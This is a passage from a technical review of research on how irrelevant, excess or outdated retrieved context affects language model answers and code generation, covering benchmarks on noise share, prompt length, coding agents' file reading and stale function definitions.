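Most of those errors came from relevant passages. Ru and colleagues conclude that models tend to trust a relevant passage as a whole, including parts that don't answer the question. That is plausible, but many of the details counted as errors may be true and simply missing from the reference, so the real error rate is probably lower than the one in the table.

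Retrieving 20 passages instead of 5 had a similar effect. The share of reference claims found in the passages rose from 61.5% to 77.6%, faithfulness from 88.1% to 92.2%, and noise sensitivity from 34.0% to 35.4%. An overall score combining the answer's correctness and completeness rose only from 51.7 to 53.4. The researchers then explicitly prompted the models to stay faithful, use the relevant information and avoid the noise. Faithfulness rose to 93.6%, but noise sensitivity also rose, to 38.1%.

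Few studies measure faithfulness for technical documentation. None of RAGChecker's ten subject areas is code or API documentation; the closest is a set of general technology questions, such as why people don't use larger cipher keys. Some studies mainly evaluate the search rather than the answers. *GuidedRAG* (Jansen op de Haar, Stähle and Gatti, 2026) does this because the quality of later stages depends heavily on the choice of language model. The experiments that control noise most carefully measure only whether answers are correct, so their results don't show whether an error was copied from the retrieved text or invented by the model.

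### Changing the share of noise

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Magic Mushroom*, always put ten passages in the prompt and varied how many were noise, from none to all ten. Retrieval precision therefore fell from 1 to 0 while the number of passages stayed the same. Their benchmark has 7,468 questions that need one piece of evidence and 3,925 that need several. GPT-4 reworded the original gold passages to produce ten versions for each question. The noise was a random mixture of four kinds:

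- copies of the gold passage with the key fact changed;
- passages on the topic with false, garbled or very little information;
- nearby paragraphs from the same Wikipedia page that do not give the answer;
- passages from pages about other questions.

The altered copies are the most similar to stale code, because they look like the gold passage but give a specific wrong answer. GPT-4 graded each response as wrong, barely relevant, partly correct or fully correct. The table shows average scores out of 100 on the simpler questions, for systems without special protection against noise.

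| Model | No retrieval | 0% noise | 10% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.8 | 84.1 | 81.1 | 73.9 | 59.9 | 44.9 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.3 | 72.7 | 70.5 | 62.9 | 41.6 | 27.5 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.8 | 81.9 | 81.0 | 75.0 | 68.3 | 58.8 | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 41.2 | 84.3 | 83.8 | 79.8 | 74.2 | 52.2 | 14.2 |

Scores fell slowly until half the passages were noise, then much faster. Zhang and colleagues call 50% a critical threshold. One possible reason is that the gold passages were in the majority below that point, so several versions of the same fact outweighed the passages that contradicted it. A search over a real repository seldom returns five separate statements of the current signature, so the threshold may not apply there.

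This repetition could also explain an apparent conflict with *The First Drop of Ink*, in which the first few distractors often caused a disproportionate share of the harm. Gao and colleagues used one gold passage. At 10% noise, Magic Mushroom still had nine gold passages, and these four models lost at most three points.

The largest drop for three of the four models came between 90% and 100% noise. Precision fell by only 0.1 in that step, but recall fell to zero because the last gold passage disappeared. Every model in the table did better at 90% noise than without retrieval, but worse at 100%.

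The models also differed in how often they declined to answer. With ten noisy passages, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 5.9% of questions, down from 14.8% without retrieval, while Qwen2.5 72B abstained on 45.3%, up from 34.7%.

When Zhang and colleagues tested each kind of noise separately, altered copies did the most harm and passages about other questions did the least. With every kind except altered copies, scores did not collapse until about 90% of the passages were noise. They also say that altered copies do serious damage when they make up only 10% of the passages, but one of their examples doesn't support this. Llama 3.1 8B with a noise-filtering method scored 40.56 at that level, and the same combination scored only 41.5 in the main test with no noise.

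### Separating topic from length

*MUDDLE* tests whether distracting documents do more harm than the same amount of unrelated text. It has 270 questions, each answerable from one long document. The prompt contains that document alone, or with two or four others. The added documents either cover a similar topic, with any that contain the answer removed, or come from those collected for other questions. All are between 10 and 40 pages long. The sources include product manuals, which makes the test closer to documentation search than most.

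| Documents in the prompt | GPT-5 mini (% correct) | Gemini 3.5 Flash (% correct) | Grok 4.3 (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 76.3 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| Source and 2 on a similar topic | 73.7 | 71.1 | 73.3 |
| Source and 2 random | 76.7 | 72.2 | 72.6 |
| Source and 4 on a similar topic | 70.7 | 72.6 | 68.2 |
| Source and 4 random | 74.8 | 71.1 | 70.7 |

For GPT-5 mini, documents on a similar topic lowered accuracy by three to four points more than random ones did, a significant difference when the researchers pooled both sizes (*p* = 0.016). Gemini's accuracy barely changed, and it was slightly higher with four similar documents than with four random ones. Each figure comes from a single run. The prompts were also not perfectly matched in length, and the median prompt with two similar documents had about 11% more characters than the one with two random documents, so length may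 explain a little of the gap.

These losses are much smaller than those in Magic Mushroom, even though retrieval precision was only 0.2 with four added documents. The models are newer, but the kind of noise probably matters at least as much. A manual for a similar product doesn't usually state a false answer to a question about the first product, while Magic Mushroom's altered copies do. The small losses in MUDDLE are therefore weak evidence that newer models can handle a stale definition.

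### Sufficient context

Precision measures the share of retrieved passages that are relevant, but those passages together may not contain enough to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a question *Q* with retrieved text *C* as having sufficient context if there is some plausible answer to *Q* given the information in *C*. The definition does not use a reference answer, so an evaluator can apply it to questions that have no verified answer.

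Text can be sufficient if the reader has to combine facts, but not if the reader has to guess a missing link. For example, "Bob's mother was born in New York" is not enough to establish where Bob was born. The text would be sufficient if it also included the facts that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory text is insufficient.

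Context can be sufficient even if the answer it supports is false. The stale definition of `fetch_with_retry` alone is sufficient, because it gives a plausible way to set the limit. If the search also returns the current definition, which is the gold passage, the retrieved text becomes more useful. But the two definitions contradict each other, so the context becomes insufficient if nothing indicates which is newer.

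Joren and colleagues had people label whether the context in 115 difficult examples was sufficient to answer the question. Given a definition of sufficient context and one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched those labels 93% of the time. The researchers then used the model to sort questions from three datasets. In Musique, whose questions require several steps, 55.4% of the questions had insufficient context, even though the dataset supplies its own passages.

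Sorting the questions by whether the retrieved context was sufficient separates failures of the search from failures of the model. With sufficient context, the models still gave wrong answers, usually more often than they abstained, and better retrieval alone would not prevent those errors. With insufficient context, strong models such as Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o still answered 35–62% of questions correctly. Some of these correct answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. Others came from parametric knowledge, sometimes with help from a retrieved passage that did not contain the answer but supplied the one fact the model lacked.

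Retrieved text also made the models less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, while GPT-4o went only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%, though it may have declined every question without retrieval because of the prompt's wording. The drop in abstention seems to conflict with Yeh and Li's finding that a random passage made Gemma abstain on questions it could answer unaided. The passages in this study came from ordinary searches or from the datasets themselves, so most were at least on topic, which may have encouraged the models to answer.

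Refusing whenever the context is insufficient would discard many correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's estimate of its confidence, and had the system abstain when the combined score was low. On HotpotQA, Gemma 2 27B's accuracy on the questions it answered was more than 10% higher at some settings than with confidence alone. Adding the label did not improve accuracy on Musique, where Gemma was right only 18.4% of the time overall.

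### Prompt length

Extra text can lower accuracy even if it contains nothing distracting. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took short problems and inserted filler between the evidence at the start of the prompt and the question at the end. "Retrieval" in the title means the model's ability to find text in its prompt, not a search of a collection, and they tested it by asking the model to repeat the evidence and the question word for word. With about 30,000 tokens in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B did this perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy at answering them was 24.2% lower than with the short prompt.

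The first filler was a set of essays, which could have distracted the model. The researchers therefore replaced the essays with blank spaces, and then blocked the model's attention to the filler altogether. In this last version, the model read exactly the same text as in the short prompt, but with a larger distance between the evidence and the question. Accuracy still fell:

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, no filler (%) | 3,750 blocked tokens (%) | 30,000 blocked tokens (%) | Mistral 7B, no filler (%) | 3,750 blocked tokens (%) | 30,000 blocked tokens (%) |
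|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three listed numbers | 97.0 | 86.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 61.0 | 32.0 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 86.1 | 84.4 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 62.4 | 49.4 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 62.8 | 51.5 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 49.1 | 42.0 |
| Writing short programs | 57.3 | 51.8 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 27.5 | 26.9 |

Ten 375-token chunks total 3,750 tokens, so ordinary RAG prompts can be long enough for small models to lose accuracy. Du and colleagues relate the losses to the token distances a model saw in training. In another test, they put blank spaces before the evidence and kept the evidence next to the question. Accuracy still fell by up to 20%, so distance can't be the whole cause.

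Two commercial models of the time were affected much less. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o's scores on the four tasks fell by 0 to 7.0 points, while the changes in Gemini 2.0's scores ranged from −3.9 to +6.2 points. The researchers did not test today's strongest models, and because the drop varies so much between models, it may be small for them.

Du and colleagues also had the model copy out the evidence, then answer from a new prompt that contained only the copy. With 26,250 tokens of essays in the original prompt, this raised Mistral's accuracy on word problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. The new prompt was both shorter and free of the essays, so the gain combines the two effects. GPT-4o gained up to four points on a test of long prompts. The method depends on the model finding the right evidence. If an assistant copied out the stale definition, the error would be harder to correct.

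In Magic Mushroom, shorter passages worked better when there was little noise, but longer ones helped when there was a lot. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the additional text helps the model identify reliable passages.

### Why the best number of passages differs

Raising *k* increases recall, but it usually lowers precision and always lengthens the prompt. A simple model keeps these effects apart:

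$$\text{accuracy}(k)=r_k\,a_k+(1-r_k)\,b_k.$$

Here *r<sub>k</sub>* is the chance that the prompt contains the needed evidence, *a<sub>k</sub>* is the model's accuracy when the evidence is present, and *b<sub>k</sub>* is its accuracy when the evidence is missing. Noise and length mostly lower *a<sub>k</sub>*, while a higher *k* raises *r<sub>k</sub>*.

Suppose that increasing *k*, the number of retrieved passages, from 3 to 10 raises the chance of retrieving the current definition from 0.6 to 0.9, and that two models answer correctly 10% of the time without it. With the definition, the noise from the extra passages lowers the first model's accuracy from 90% to 85%, but its overall accuracy still rises from 58% to 77.5%. The second model's accuracy with the definition drops from 80% to 50%, so its overall accuracy falls from 52% to 46%. The first model therefore does better with ten passages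 and the second with three.

A better search can change that choice. If three passages already include the definition 90% of the time and ten include it 95% of the time, the first model scores 82% with three and about 81% with ten. (All these figures are invented.)

In *EviCast*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) use a similar weighted average to predict whether retrieval will help before running the whole system. They measure how a model responds to different combinations of evidence, then how often each search method returns those combinations. On HotpotQA, this gave the right decision for all 14 search set-ups they tested, with 80% fewer calls to the model. They also show that precision alone can be too crude a measure. For a question that needs two facts, a search might return a distractor with either the passage that contains the answer or a passage that only leads to it. Precision is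 1/2 in both cases, but the first pair may be far more useful.

*Understanding the Design Decisions of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Zhao, Shao and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of recall by gradually replacing gold documents with distracting ones. With GPT-4o mini, retrieval beat answering without documents once recall reached 0.4 on HotpotQA, but only at perfect recall on TriviaQA, whose questions are mostly about well-known facts. Each replacement lowered precision as well as recall, so these thresholds reflect both.

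Even with every gold document and no added noise, retrieval turned a correct answer into a wrong one for 2.4–6.9% of all the general-knowledge questions, depending on the model and dataset. One question asked when the Indian Institute of Science received its current name. The passage linked 1909 to the institute's founding and 1958 to its university status, and the model answered "1958". A judge that looked only for the date would find it in the passage, but the passage doesn't support the claim that the institute received its name that year.

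Zhao and colleagues then varied *k* with an ordinary embedding search. For general-knowledge questions, the best value was between 5 and 10. Going from 5 to 10 documents significantly improved results for all nine combinations of model and dataset, while going from 10 to 15 improved only one. Recall also rose quickly at first and levelled off after 10.

For code that uses Python libraries, with API documentation as the retrieved text, they found no such pattern. GPT-4o mini did best with one document on one set of tasks and with 16 on another. Recall was lower on the first set, so retrieving more documents often added noise without adding the one the model needed. Some of the variation may be chance, because the code datasets had at most 200 problems each, while the others had 2,000 questions each.

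## How noise changes generated code

Suppose the developer asks the assistant to write the code instead of explaining it, and the assistant includes the line `fetch_with_retry(url, retries=3)`. The current function has no `retries` argument, so Python stops with a `TypeError` when it reaches that line. A forty-line program with one wrong argument fails its test and scores zero, while an explanation scored claim by claim still gets 0.75 for correctness if one claim in four is wrong.

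Small losses in accuracy also multiply across calls. If a new function calls five others from the project and the model gets each call right 95% of the time, it gets all five right 77% of the time (0.95⁵). If noise lowers per-call accuracy to 90%, it gets all five right only 59% of the time. These numbers are invented and assume independent errors, but they show how a pass rate can fall sharply when noise changes only a few tokens.

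However, software can check code in ways it can't check prose. A compiler for a typed language would reject the wrong argument before the program ran, and in Python, a test would expose it. An agent can then read the error message, search again and correct the call. Dai and colleagues describe this loop as the way coding agents tell plausible inventions from working code. But the loop catches only mistakes that cause an error or fail a test. If the old argument counted only the attempts after the first, a model might give `max_attempts` the same meaning and write `max_attempts=2` for three attempts. The program would run but give up one attempt early, and nobody would notice unless a test counted the attempts.

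### Similar code and the functions to call

Many code generation systems search the repository for code similar to what they need to write. In *What to Retrieve for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation?*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared such code with two other kinds of information: the text above the new function in the same file, such as imports and class definitions, and the project functions that the correct solution calls, which they call APIs. They tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash on RepoExec and CoderEval, two collections of functions from real projects, with tests. The scores are the percentage of functions that passed their tests in one attempt.

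| Information added to the task description | RepoExec, GPT | RepoExec, Gemini | CoderEval, GPT | CoderEval, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.62 | 16.90 | 18.26 | 17.39 |
| Similar code | 16.90 | 17.18 | 20.00 | 13.48 |
| APIs | 25.63 | 26.20 | 25.65 | 22.61 |
| Same file | 29.01 | 30.99 | 30.43 | 23.04 |
| Same file and similar code | 22.53 | 24.22 | 14.35 | 13.91 |
| Same file and APIs | 37.75 | 38.59 | 36.52 | 25.22 |
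| All three | 29.86 | 32.67 | 19.57 | 22.17 |

The file and the APIs worked best together, and adding similar code lowered the score in all four columns. Gu and colleagues put the harm at up to 15% in their summary, but the largest drop in their results was 17 points, or nearly half, when GPT-4o mini's score on CoderEval fell from 36.52 to 19.57. Similar code on its own changed the score little in three of the four columns, perhaps because few answers were correct to begin with.

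The search for similar code even had an unfair advantage, because it used the correct solution to find the five closest snippets. Systems without that help had mixed results. On CoderEval with GPT-4o mini, RepoCoder scored 14.35 and RLCoder, which trains its retriever by reinforcement learning, scored 16.52, both below the 18.26 the model scored with no retrieved code. On RepoExec, the same file alone gave a score of 29.01, while RepoCoder scored 19.72 and RLCoder scored 31.55.

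The harm from similar code seems to contradict the chunking experiments, in which code from other files clearly improved completions. Gu and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the task. A completion needs only a few lines, and a repository often contains similar ones. To write a whole function, the model needs an example that does the same job, which the repository may not contain. If it doesn't, the search still returns its five closest matches, and the model imitates code written for another purpose.

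That is a plausible reason, but the study doesn't isolate it. Five snippets also make the prompt longer, and the researchers did not compare them with the same amount of random code. They did find that length could matter, since some tasks that the models solved with APIs alone failed when the file's text was added, and these had much longer prompts than the tasks they solved both ways.

Unneeded APIs seem to do less harm than unneeded snippets. A model can leave an unneeded function uncalled, whereas a similar snippet contains a whole solution to copy. The researchers built AllianceCoder, which predicts which project functions a solution will need and searches for their descriptions. With GPT-4o mini on CoderEval, it found only 17% of the functions that the correct solutions called, and in 73% of tasks it retrieved more functions than the solution used, so most of what it retrieved must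 have been unnecessary. It still scored 36.52, which was six points above the score with the file alone and equal to the score with the correct APIs.

### Errors that retrieval adds

Researchers had already warned that retrieval could fail to help with code. CodeRAG-Bench, a 2024 benchmark of programming exercises, library use and repository tasks, showed that correct documents improved many results, but that search tools often missed the useful ones and some models gained little from extra text. The models it tested are now old, but later studies still use its collections.

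*Context-Augmented Code Generation Using Programming Knowledge Graphs* (Seddik, Seddik and colleagues, 2026) tested models on short Python exercises from two standard sets, HumanEval and MBPP, along with code retrieved from a general collection of questions and answers. Retrieval with a plain BM25 search lowered the pass rate of all five small open models on both sets. The average fell from 49.0% to 34.8% on HumanEval and from 45.4% to 35.2% on MBPP. The text retrieved for HumanEval averaged little more than 200 tokens, so its content probably did more harm than its length.

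The paper's own method retrieves a smaller unit, such as a single loop or condition. It raised the averages to 55.0% and 48.2% but also changed how the remaining programs failed. The table shows error counts on MBPP with and without retrieval.

| Error | What happened | StarCoder2-7B | CodeLlama-7B | DeepSeek-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion | The program ran but gave a wrong result | 198 → 147 | 180 → 162 | 135 → 146 |
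| Name | The program used a name that it had not defined | 51 → 64 | 138 → 65 | 64 → 78 |
| Type | A value or argument did not fit the operation | 11 → 8 | 28 → 37 | 4 → 16 |
| Indentation | The spacing at the start of a line was invalid | 0 → 18 | – | – |
| All errors, including rarer kinds | | 265 → 244 | 357 → 269 | 208 → 249 |

CodeLlama made less than half as many name errors with retrieval, which suggests that the retrieved code supplied names it could use. StarCoder2 made 18 indentation errors with retrieval and none without it. Python uses indentation to mark which lines belong together, so a block copied from inside another function can break the program even if its logic is right. DeepSeek-Coder's type errors rose from 4 to 16, and the researchers suspect that it copied patterns written for other kinds of input. They did not trace individual errors to retrieved lines, so these explanations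 are reasonable guesses.

An indentation error is easy to find because Python cannot run the file. About 60% of the failures with retrieval were still assertion errors, in which the program ran but gave a wrong result. Without a test, a developer might accept such a program. Retrieval also did more harm than good on two kinds of exercise, string processing and data structures, where a nearly right solution is often useless.

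Averages hide how much damage the bad cases do. Sorokin, Sedykh and Malykh (2026), in *Hierarchical Embedding Fusion for Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, therefore tested a code completion model on examples chosen because retrieval looked harmful. They rated a retrieved chunk *c* by the change it made to the likelihood of the reference completion *y*\*, given the code *x* before the cursor:

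$$\Delta(x,c)=\log p(y^*\mid x,c)-\log p(y^*\mid x).$$

If a chunk lowers the probability of the reference completion from 0.4 to 0.1, Δ is log(0.25), or about −1.39. The test used only examples for which the scorer rated every retrieved chunk as harmful. Without retrieved code, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B scored 18.10 on CodeBLEU, which measures how closely generated code matches a reference in wording, syntax and the flow of data. With 4,000 tokens of retrieved code in the prompt, it scored 14.40, a fifth lower. (Researchers can also use such ratings to train filters.)

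The selection builds some loss into the result, so the test indicates how large the damage is but not how often it occurs. The model is also very small, and CodeBLEU is a weaker measure than a test suite because a correct program written differently from the reference can score badly.

### One example or several

A code review is a short comment on someone's code. It can't be run against tests, so researchers usually score a generated review by how closely it resembles what a human reviewer wrote. In *When More Retrieval Hurts*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B past reviews of similar code as examples and varied their number. They used two datasets, one covering nine programming languages and the other only Java. They scored the generated reviews with BLEU-4, which counts shared sequences of up to four words.

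| Past reviews in the prompt | Nine languages | Java |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.84 | 5.12 |
| Random | 11.29 | 10.88 |
| Best match | 12.32 | 12.96 |
| Best three | 11.76 | 11.74 |
| Best five | 10.81 | 10.80 |

Retrieving one review gave better results than retrieving three, and three gave better results than five. Meng and colleagues suggest that several reviews give the model conflicting cues about what to criticise and in what tone.

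More surprisingly, random reviews produced 84% of the gain from the best match on the first dataset and 73% on the second, even though they concerned other code. Without an example, the model tended to describe what the code did. Any example showed it that a review should be a brief criticism, and BLEU gives that shorter form a higher score, so most of the gain probably came from style. Five well-matched reviews led to slightly lower BLEU scores than random ones did, but a lower score does not necessarily mean that the model found fewer faults.

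### What coding agents read

In those experiments, the model receives all the retrieved text before it starts. A coding agent chooses what to read as it works, so it can follow a call to its definition, but it can also open a dozen useless files.

*ContextBench* (2026) compares the code agents read with the code they needed. Its 1,136 tasks come from 66 repositories in eight programming languages, and each asks for a change that resolves an issue (a bug report or feature request). Developers identified the needed code, called the gold context, by tracing what a known solution depended on. They then checked their selection, usually by asking a model to solve the task from that code alone. The table gives results on 500 of the tasks for four models using mini-SWE-agent, a simple agent that explores a repository with ordinary shell commands.

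| Model | File recall (%) | File precision (%) | Line recall (%) | Line precision (%) | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.0 | 66.5 | 58.8 | 37.4 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5 | 68.2 | 70.9 | 60.6 | 30.1 | 47.2 |
| Devstral 2 | 66.0 | 69.3 | 40.4 | 48.5 | 40.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.7 | 75.2 | 31.3 | 52.9 | 36.4 |

The agents mostly read the right files, but they read a lot in them that they did not need. Seven in ten of the lines GPT-5 read were outside the gold context.

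Lower precision was not associated with fewer solved tasks. Gemini was the most precise model but solved the fewest tasks, while models with higher file recall solved more. The same pattern appeared when the researchers tested GPT-5 with different agents. Prometheus, which explores a graph of the repository, had the lowest line precision of the five agents, at 19.5%, but solved the most tasks, at 51.2%. The researchers warn that too much irrelevant code can impair a model's reasoning, but they did not test this by adding or removing code.

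Models also lost some of the right code after finding it. By the final stage, GPT-5 had lost about 18% of the context it had retrieved, Claude about 20%, and Gemini and Devstral about 43% each. If an agent retrieves the current definition of `fetch_with_retry` at step 4 but has lost track of it by step 20, even a perfect search hasn't helped.

Some of the extra reading may have been useful, because an agent often has to open a file to rule it out, and a different solution might depend on different code. The choice of solution seems to make little difference here, since gold contexts traced from two different working solutions to the same issue overlapped by 95% on average in a check of 82 tasks. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) still treats the share of non-gold code only as a diagnostic, because some useful files may never have been labelled.

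Comparisons between runs also confuse cause and effect. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) describes a tipping point beyond which opening more files is a sign that an agent is struggling. A difficult bug makes an agent read more and also makes it more likely to fail, so the reading need not have caused the failure. Separating the effect of the extra code from the effect of the bug's difficulty requires an experiment that changes the code in the prompt and keeps the task the same.

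### Stronger models and the price of noise

Seddik and colleagues also tested commercial models on their exercises. BM25 search lowered HumanEval scores by 14.2 points for the small open models, but by an average of 1.8 points for four commercial ones. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 96.3% to 95.1%. Stronger models are evidently less affected by bad examples, but these exercises are self-contained, and a model that can already solve them needs little from the search results.

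Work on a real repository is a harder test because the model needs the project's code. In *Skip the Compressor*, Yang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 the text of 300 recent issues, with one selection of code for each issue. The model had one attempt to write a patch, a set of code changes. For each issue, every search method had the same token limit. The middle columns describe the selections made for GPT-5.6.

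| Code in the prompt | Lines from files that need editing (%) | Issues with no such file shown (%) | Solved, GPT-5.6 (%) | Solved, Claude Opus 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 8.7 | 13.0 |
| Chunks found by embedding search | 16.5 | 27.5 | 22.7 | 33.7 |
| Chunks found by BM25 | 20.9 | 26.2 | 29.0 | 34.0 |
| Whole files found by BM25 | 41.8 | 29.2 | 34.3 | 34.0 |
| Files chosen by the model, with related excerpts | 51.7 | 3.4 | 43.7 | 46.7 |
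| Only the files that need editing | – | – | 49.3 | 46.3 |

These models still solved many fewer issues when the search was poor. One issue contained a shell script that ran the commands `dvc add` and `dvc diff`. BM25 filled the prompt with seven test files that used the same commands, but missed the file that needed the fix. Much of the loss must come from missing files like this, since the three searches found none of the files that needed editing for more than a quarter of the issues.

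Extra code did much less damage when the context usually included the right files. Claude solved about as many issues with its own selections, which averaged 27,100 tokens, as with the files that needed editing, which averaged 12,200. GPT-5.6's solve rate was 5.7 points lower with its own selections, but these also left out about a fifth of the files that needed editing. Some of the added excerpts were probably helpful, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise.

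Sam-Bodden (2026), in *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, came closer to isolating the effect of noise. He used SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 real issues, and took the 70 usable tasks whose solutions change two or more files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received either the whole of each file to be changed or only the parts that the solution edits. It solved 19 tasks with whole files and 25 with the edited parts. The difference was not significant (*p* = 0.07), and the edited parts also revealed where to make the changes. When he repeated the edited-parts run with identical settings, the model solved 23 tasks and the outcome of six changed, so a gap of a few tasks could easily be chance. The difference in token use was much clearer, at about 94,000 tokens of code per solved task with whole files and 19,000 with the edited parts.

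For recent strong models, missing code still reduces the number of tasks solved, while ordinary surplus code seems mainly to increase token use. Studies of failed attempts are consistent with this. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), more than half of the failures of a model with 30 billion parameters occurred because it didn't find the right file. Two larger models mostly failed by writing the wrong change after they had reached the right lines. In *SWE-sweep* (2026), which tests whether agents can find and fix bugs on their own, agents running the model Sol read at least one relevant file in 98 runs out of 100. Even when agents edited every relevant file, most of the bugs remained. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found that files of project notes made no measurable difference to two leading agents, and it attributes failures to a lack of skill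 in writing the change. With only 17 tasks, that study could have missed an effect of up to 10 or 15 points.

Reading took 76.1% of all tokens when mini-SWE-agent worked on SWE-bench Verified with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *SWE-Pruner* (2026). Code that an agent reads early stays in its prompt, so it adds to the input tokens at each later step. On the larger projects in *LoLBench* (2026), locating code accounted for 52.4% of the input tokens that the provider had not already cached. Much of this reading is necessary, since an agent has to read code to change it.

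Coding agents clearly do some retrieval they don't need. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that in 64–92% of tasks, depending on the agent and model, the agent fetched code that an earlier step had already returned in full. These repeats made up 5–11% of the cost. In Claude Code, half of them occurred because a sub-agent had read the code and passed on only a summary, so the main agent had to read it again. Agents also keep exploring after they have enough information. In the *JET* (2026) experiments, agents had to answer questions about a repository after every step, and on many questions the average score levelled off while the agents went on exploring.

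Having an agent read less can save many tokens without an obvious drop in the share of tasks it solves. *ContextSniper* (2026) reduced an agent's average use from 1.36 million tokens per task to 0.66 million, while the share of tasks solved went from 26% to 24%, a difference of one task in fifty. The researchers claim only the token saving, because the final check failed to work at different rates in the two sets of runs.

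None of these experiments deliberately gave a strong agent a stale definition or a buggy near-copy of a function, which are harder to dismiss than surplus code. The closest evidence comes from *RepoMirage* (2026), which altered the repositories in three ways and left the issues unchanged. Eight models solved an average of 66.8% of the issues before the changes and 49.8% after. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 16% fewer issues, and the older GPT-4.1 solved 53% fewer.

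## Outdated code and flawed documentation

An old definition of a function such as `fetch_with_retry` comes from the right project and has the right name and a plausible signature, so a search that ranks passages by relevance may well place it as high as the current one.

In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured this problem on facts from Wikipedia. They compared monthly snapshots to find facts that had changed, then wrote questions that each had a current answer and an outdated one. They then searched a collection that held both versions of each article. BM25 returned a current document among its first five results for 87.1% of questions and an outdated one for 88.4%. Of two embedding models, the one that found more current passages also found more outdated ones.

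Putting a version number in the question may not help a search find the documentation for that version. Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (*VersionRAG*, 2025) asked an ordinary embedding search for the default value of the `bias` parameter of `torch.nn.Transformer` in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine learning library. That version has no such parameter. The search ranked the page for version 2.0 last of seven, behind pages for later versions that do describe `bias`. The wrong pages here were newer than the right one, so a page's age matters less than whether it matches the version the project uses.

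### The stale-snippet experiment

Weng and colleagues tested how a model uses an outdated function definition. They searched the histories of five Python projects (Click, Flask, HTTPX, Requests and Rich) for commits, or saved changes, that altered a function's arguments. They took the stale snippet from the code just before each commit and the current snippet from the code just after it. They narrowed 31 candidates to 19, then kept the 17 for which Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct wrote the right call when given the current snippet. They also tested GPT-4.1 mini.

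For each prompt, the model had to complete a short function by calling the helper. Snippets had arbitrary labels and no dates, so nothing in the prompt marked which was current. The table shows how many of the 17 outputs matched the old form of the call and how many matched the current form. Some matched neither.

| Snippets in the prompt | Qwen, old call | Qwen, current call | GPT-4.1 mini, old call | GPT-4.1 mini, current call |
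|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current only | 0 | 17 | 0 | 15 |
| Stale only | 15 | 0 | 13 | 1 |
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Current, then stale | 4 | – | 5 | – |
| Stale, then current | 4 | – | 5 | – |

With both snippets in the prompt, Qwen wrote the old call in 23.5% of cases and GPT-4.1 mini in 29.4%, whichever snippet came first.

The failure with `chop_cells`, a helper in Rich, is typical. The current version needs three arguments, and the previous version needed two. When the prompt contained only the previous definition, both models wrote a call with two arguments. The call matches that definition, but in the current project Python would raise an error for the missing argument. Of the 28 old calls the two models wrote from stale snippets alone, 22 left out a new argument, and another five kept an argument that the function no longer accepts. In the last case, Qwen wrote its own copy of the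 old helper and called that. Such a program might run, which would hide the mistake.

Without a snippet, both models got only one call right, to `Session.get` in Requests, a common function they had probably learned in training. Given the stale definition of `Session.get`, Qwen wrote the old, incorrect call instead.

The other stale-only results are less surprising because the models had no other definition to rely on, though contextual entrainment may also have contributed. The prompts with both snippets are a better test of judgement, although they included no dates.

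Weng and colleagues conclude that including current code matters more than where it appears. They do not explain why the models usually avoided the old call when they saw both versions. Most of the changes had added an argument, so the models may have chosen the longer argument list. The results for `_nullpager`, a helper in Click, fit this explanation. Its old version took three arguments, its current version takes two, and the function to be completed supplied variables for all three. Qwen wrote the old call whichever version came first. One case is weak evidence, but if the explanation is right, adding the current definition might help less when an argument has only been renamed, as `retries` was.

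The difference between stale and current snippets is statistically significant (*p* < 0.001 for both models), but 17 cases are too few to estimate its size precisely. The 95% interval for Qwen's stale-only rate runs from 66% to 97%. Selecting cases that Qwen could solve also raised its rate somewhat. On the 19 unfiltered cases, it wrote 15 old calls (79%).

The scoring matched the text of each call against patterns and ran no code, so it could count a call as outdated even if the missing argument had a default value and the program would have worked. It could also miss a correct call written in an unusual form, which Weng and colleagues suspect happened with one HTTPX function.

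The prompt also told the model to complete the function "by calling the repository helper shown in the retrieved context". This pushed the model to trust the snippet, and the researchers describe the stale-only result as an upper bound. In their earlier trials, strong models could ignore misleading snippets if the prompt named the intended API. Every stale snippet was only one commit old, and the study left out functions that developers had renamed, moved or removed.

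### Old and current passages together

Ouyang and colleagues ran a much larger test of prompts that contain both versions, with 10,000 questions about encyclopedia facts instead of code. They gave the model the current date and each passage's last-modified date, and told it to prefer the newest information. Every prompt summarised below had three passages, one of them current and correct. Answers that were neither correct nor wrong expressed uncertainty.

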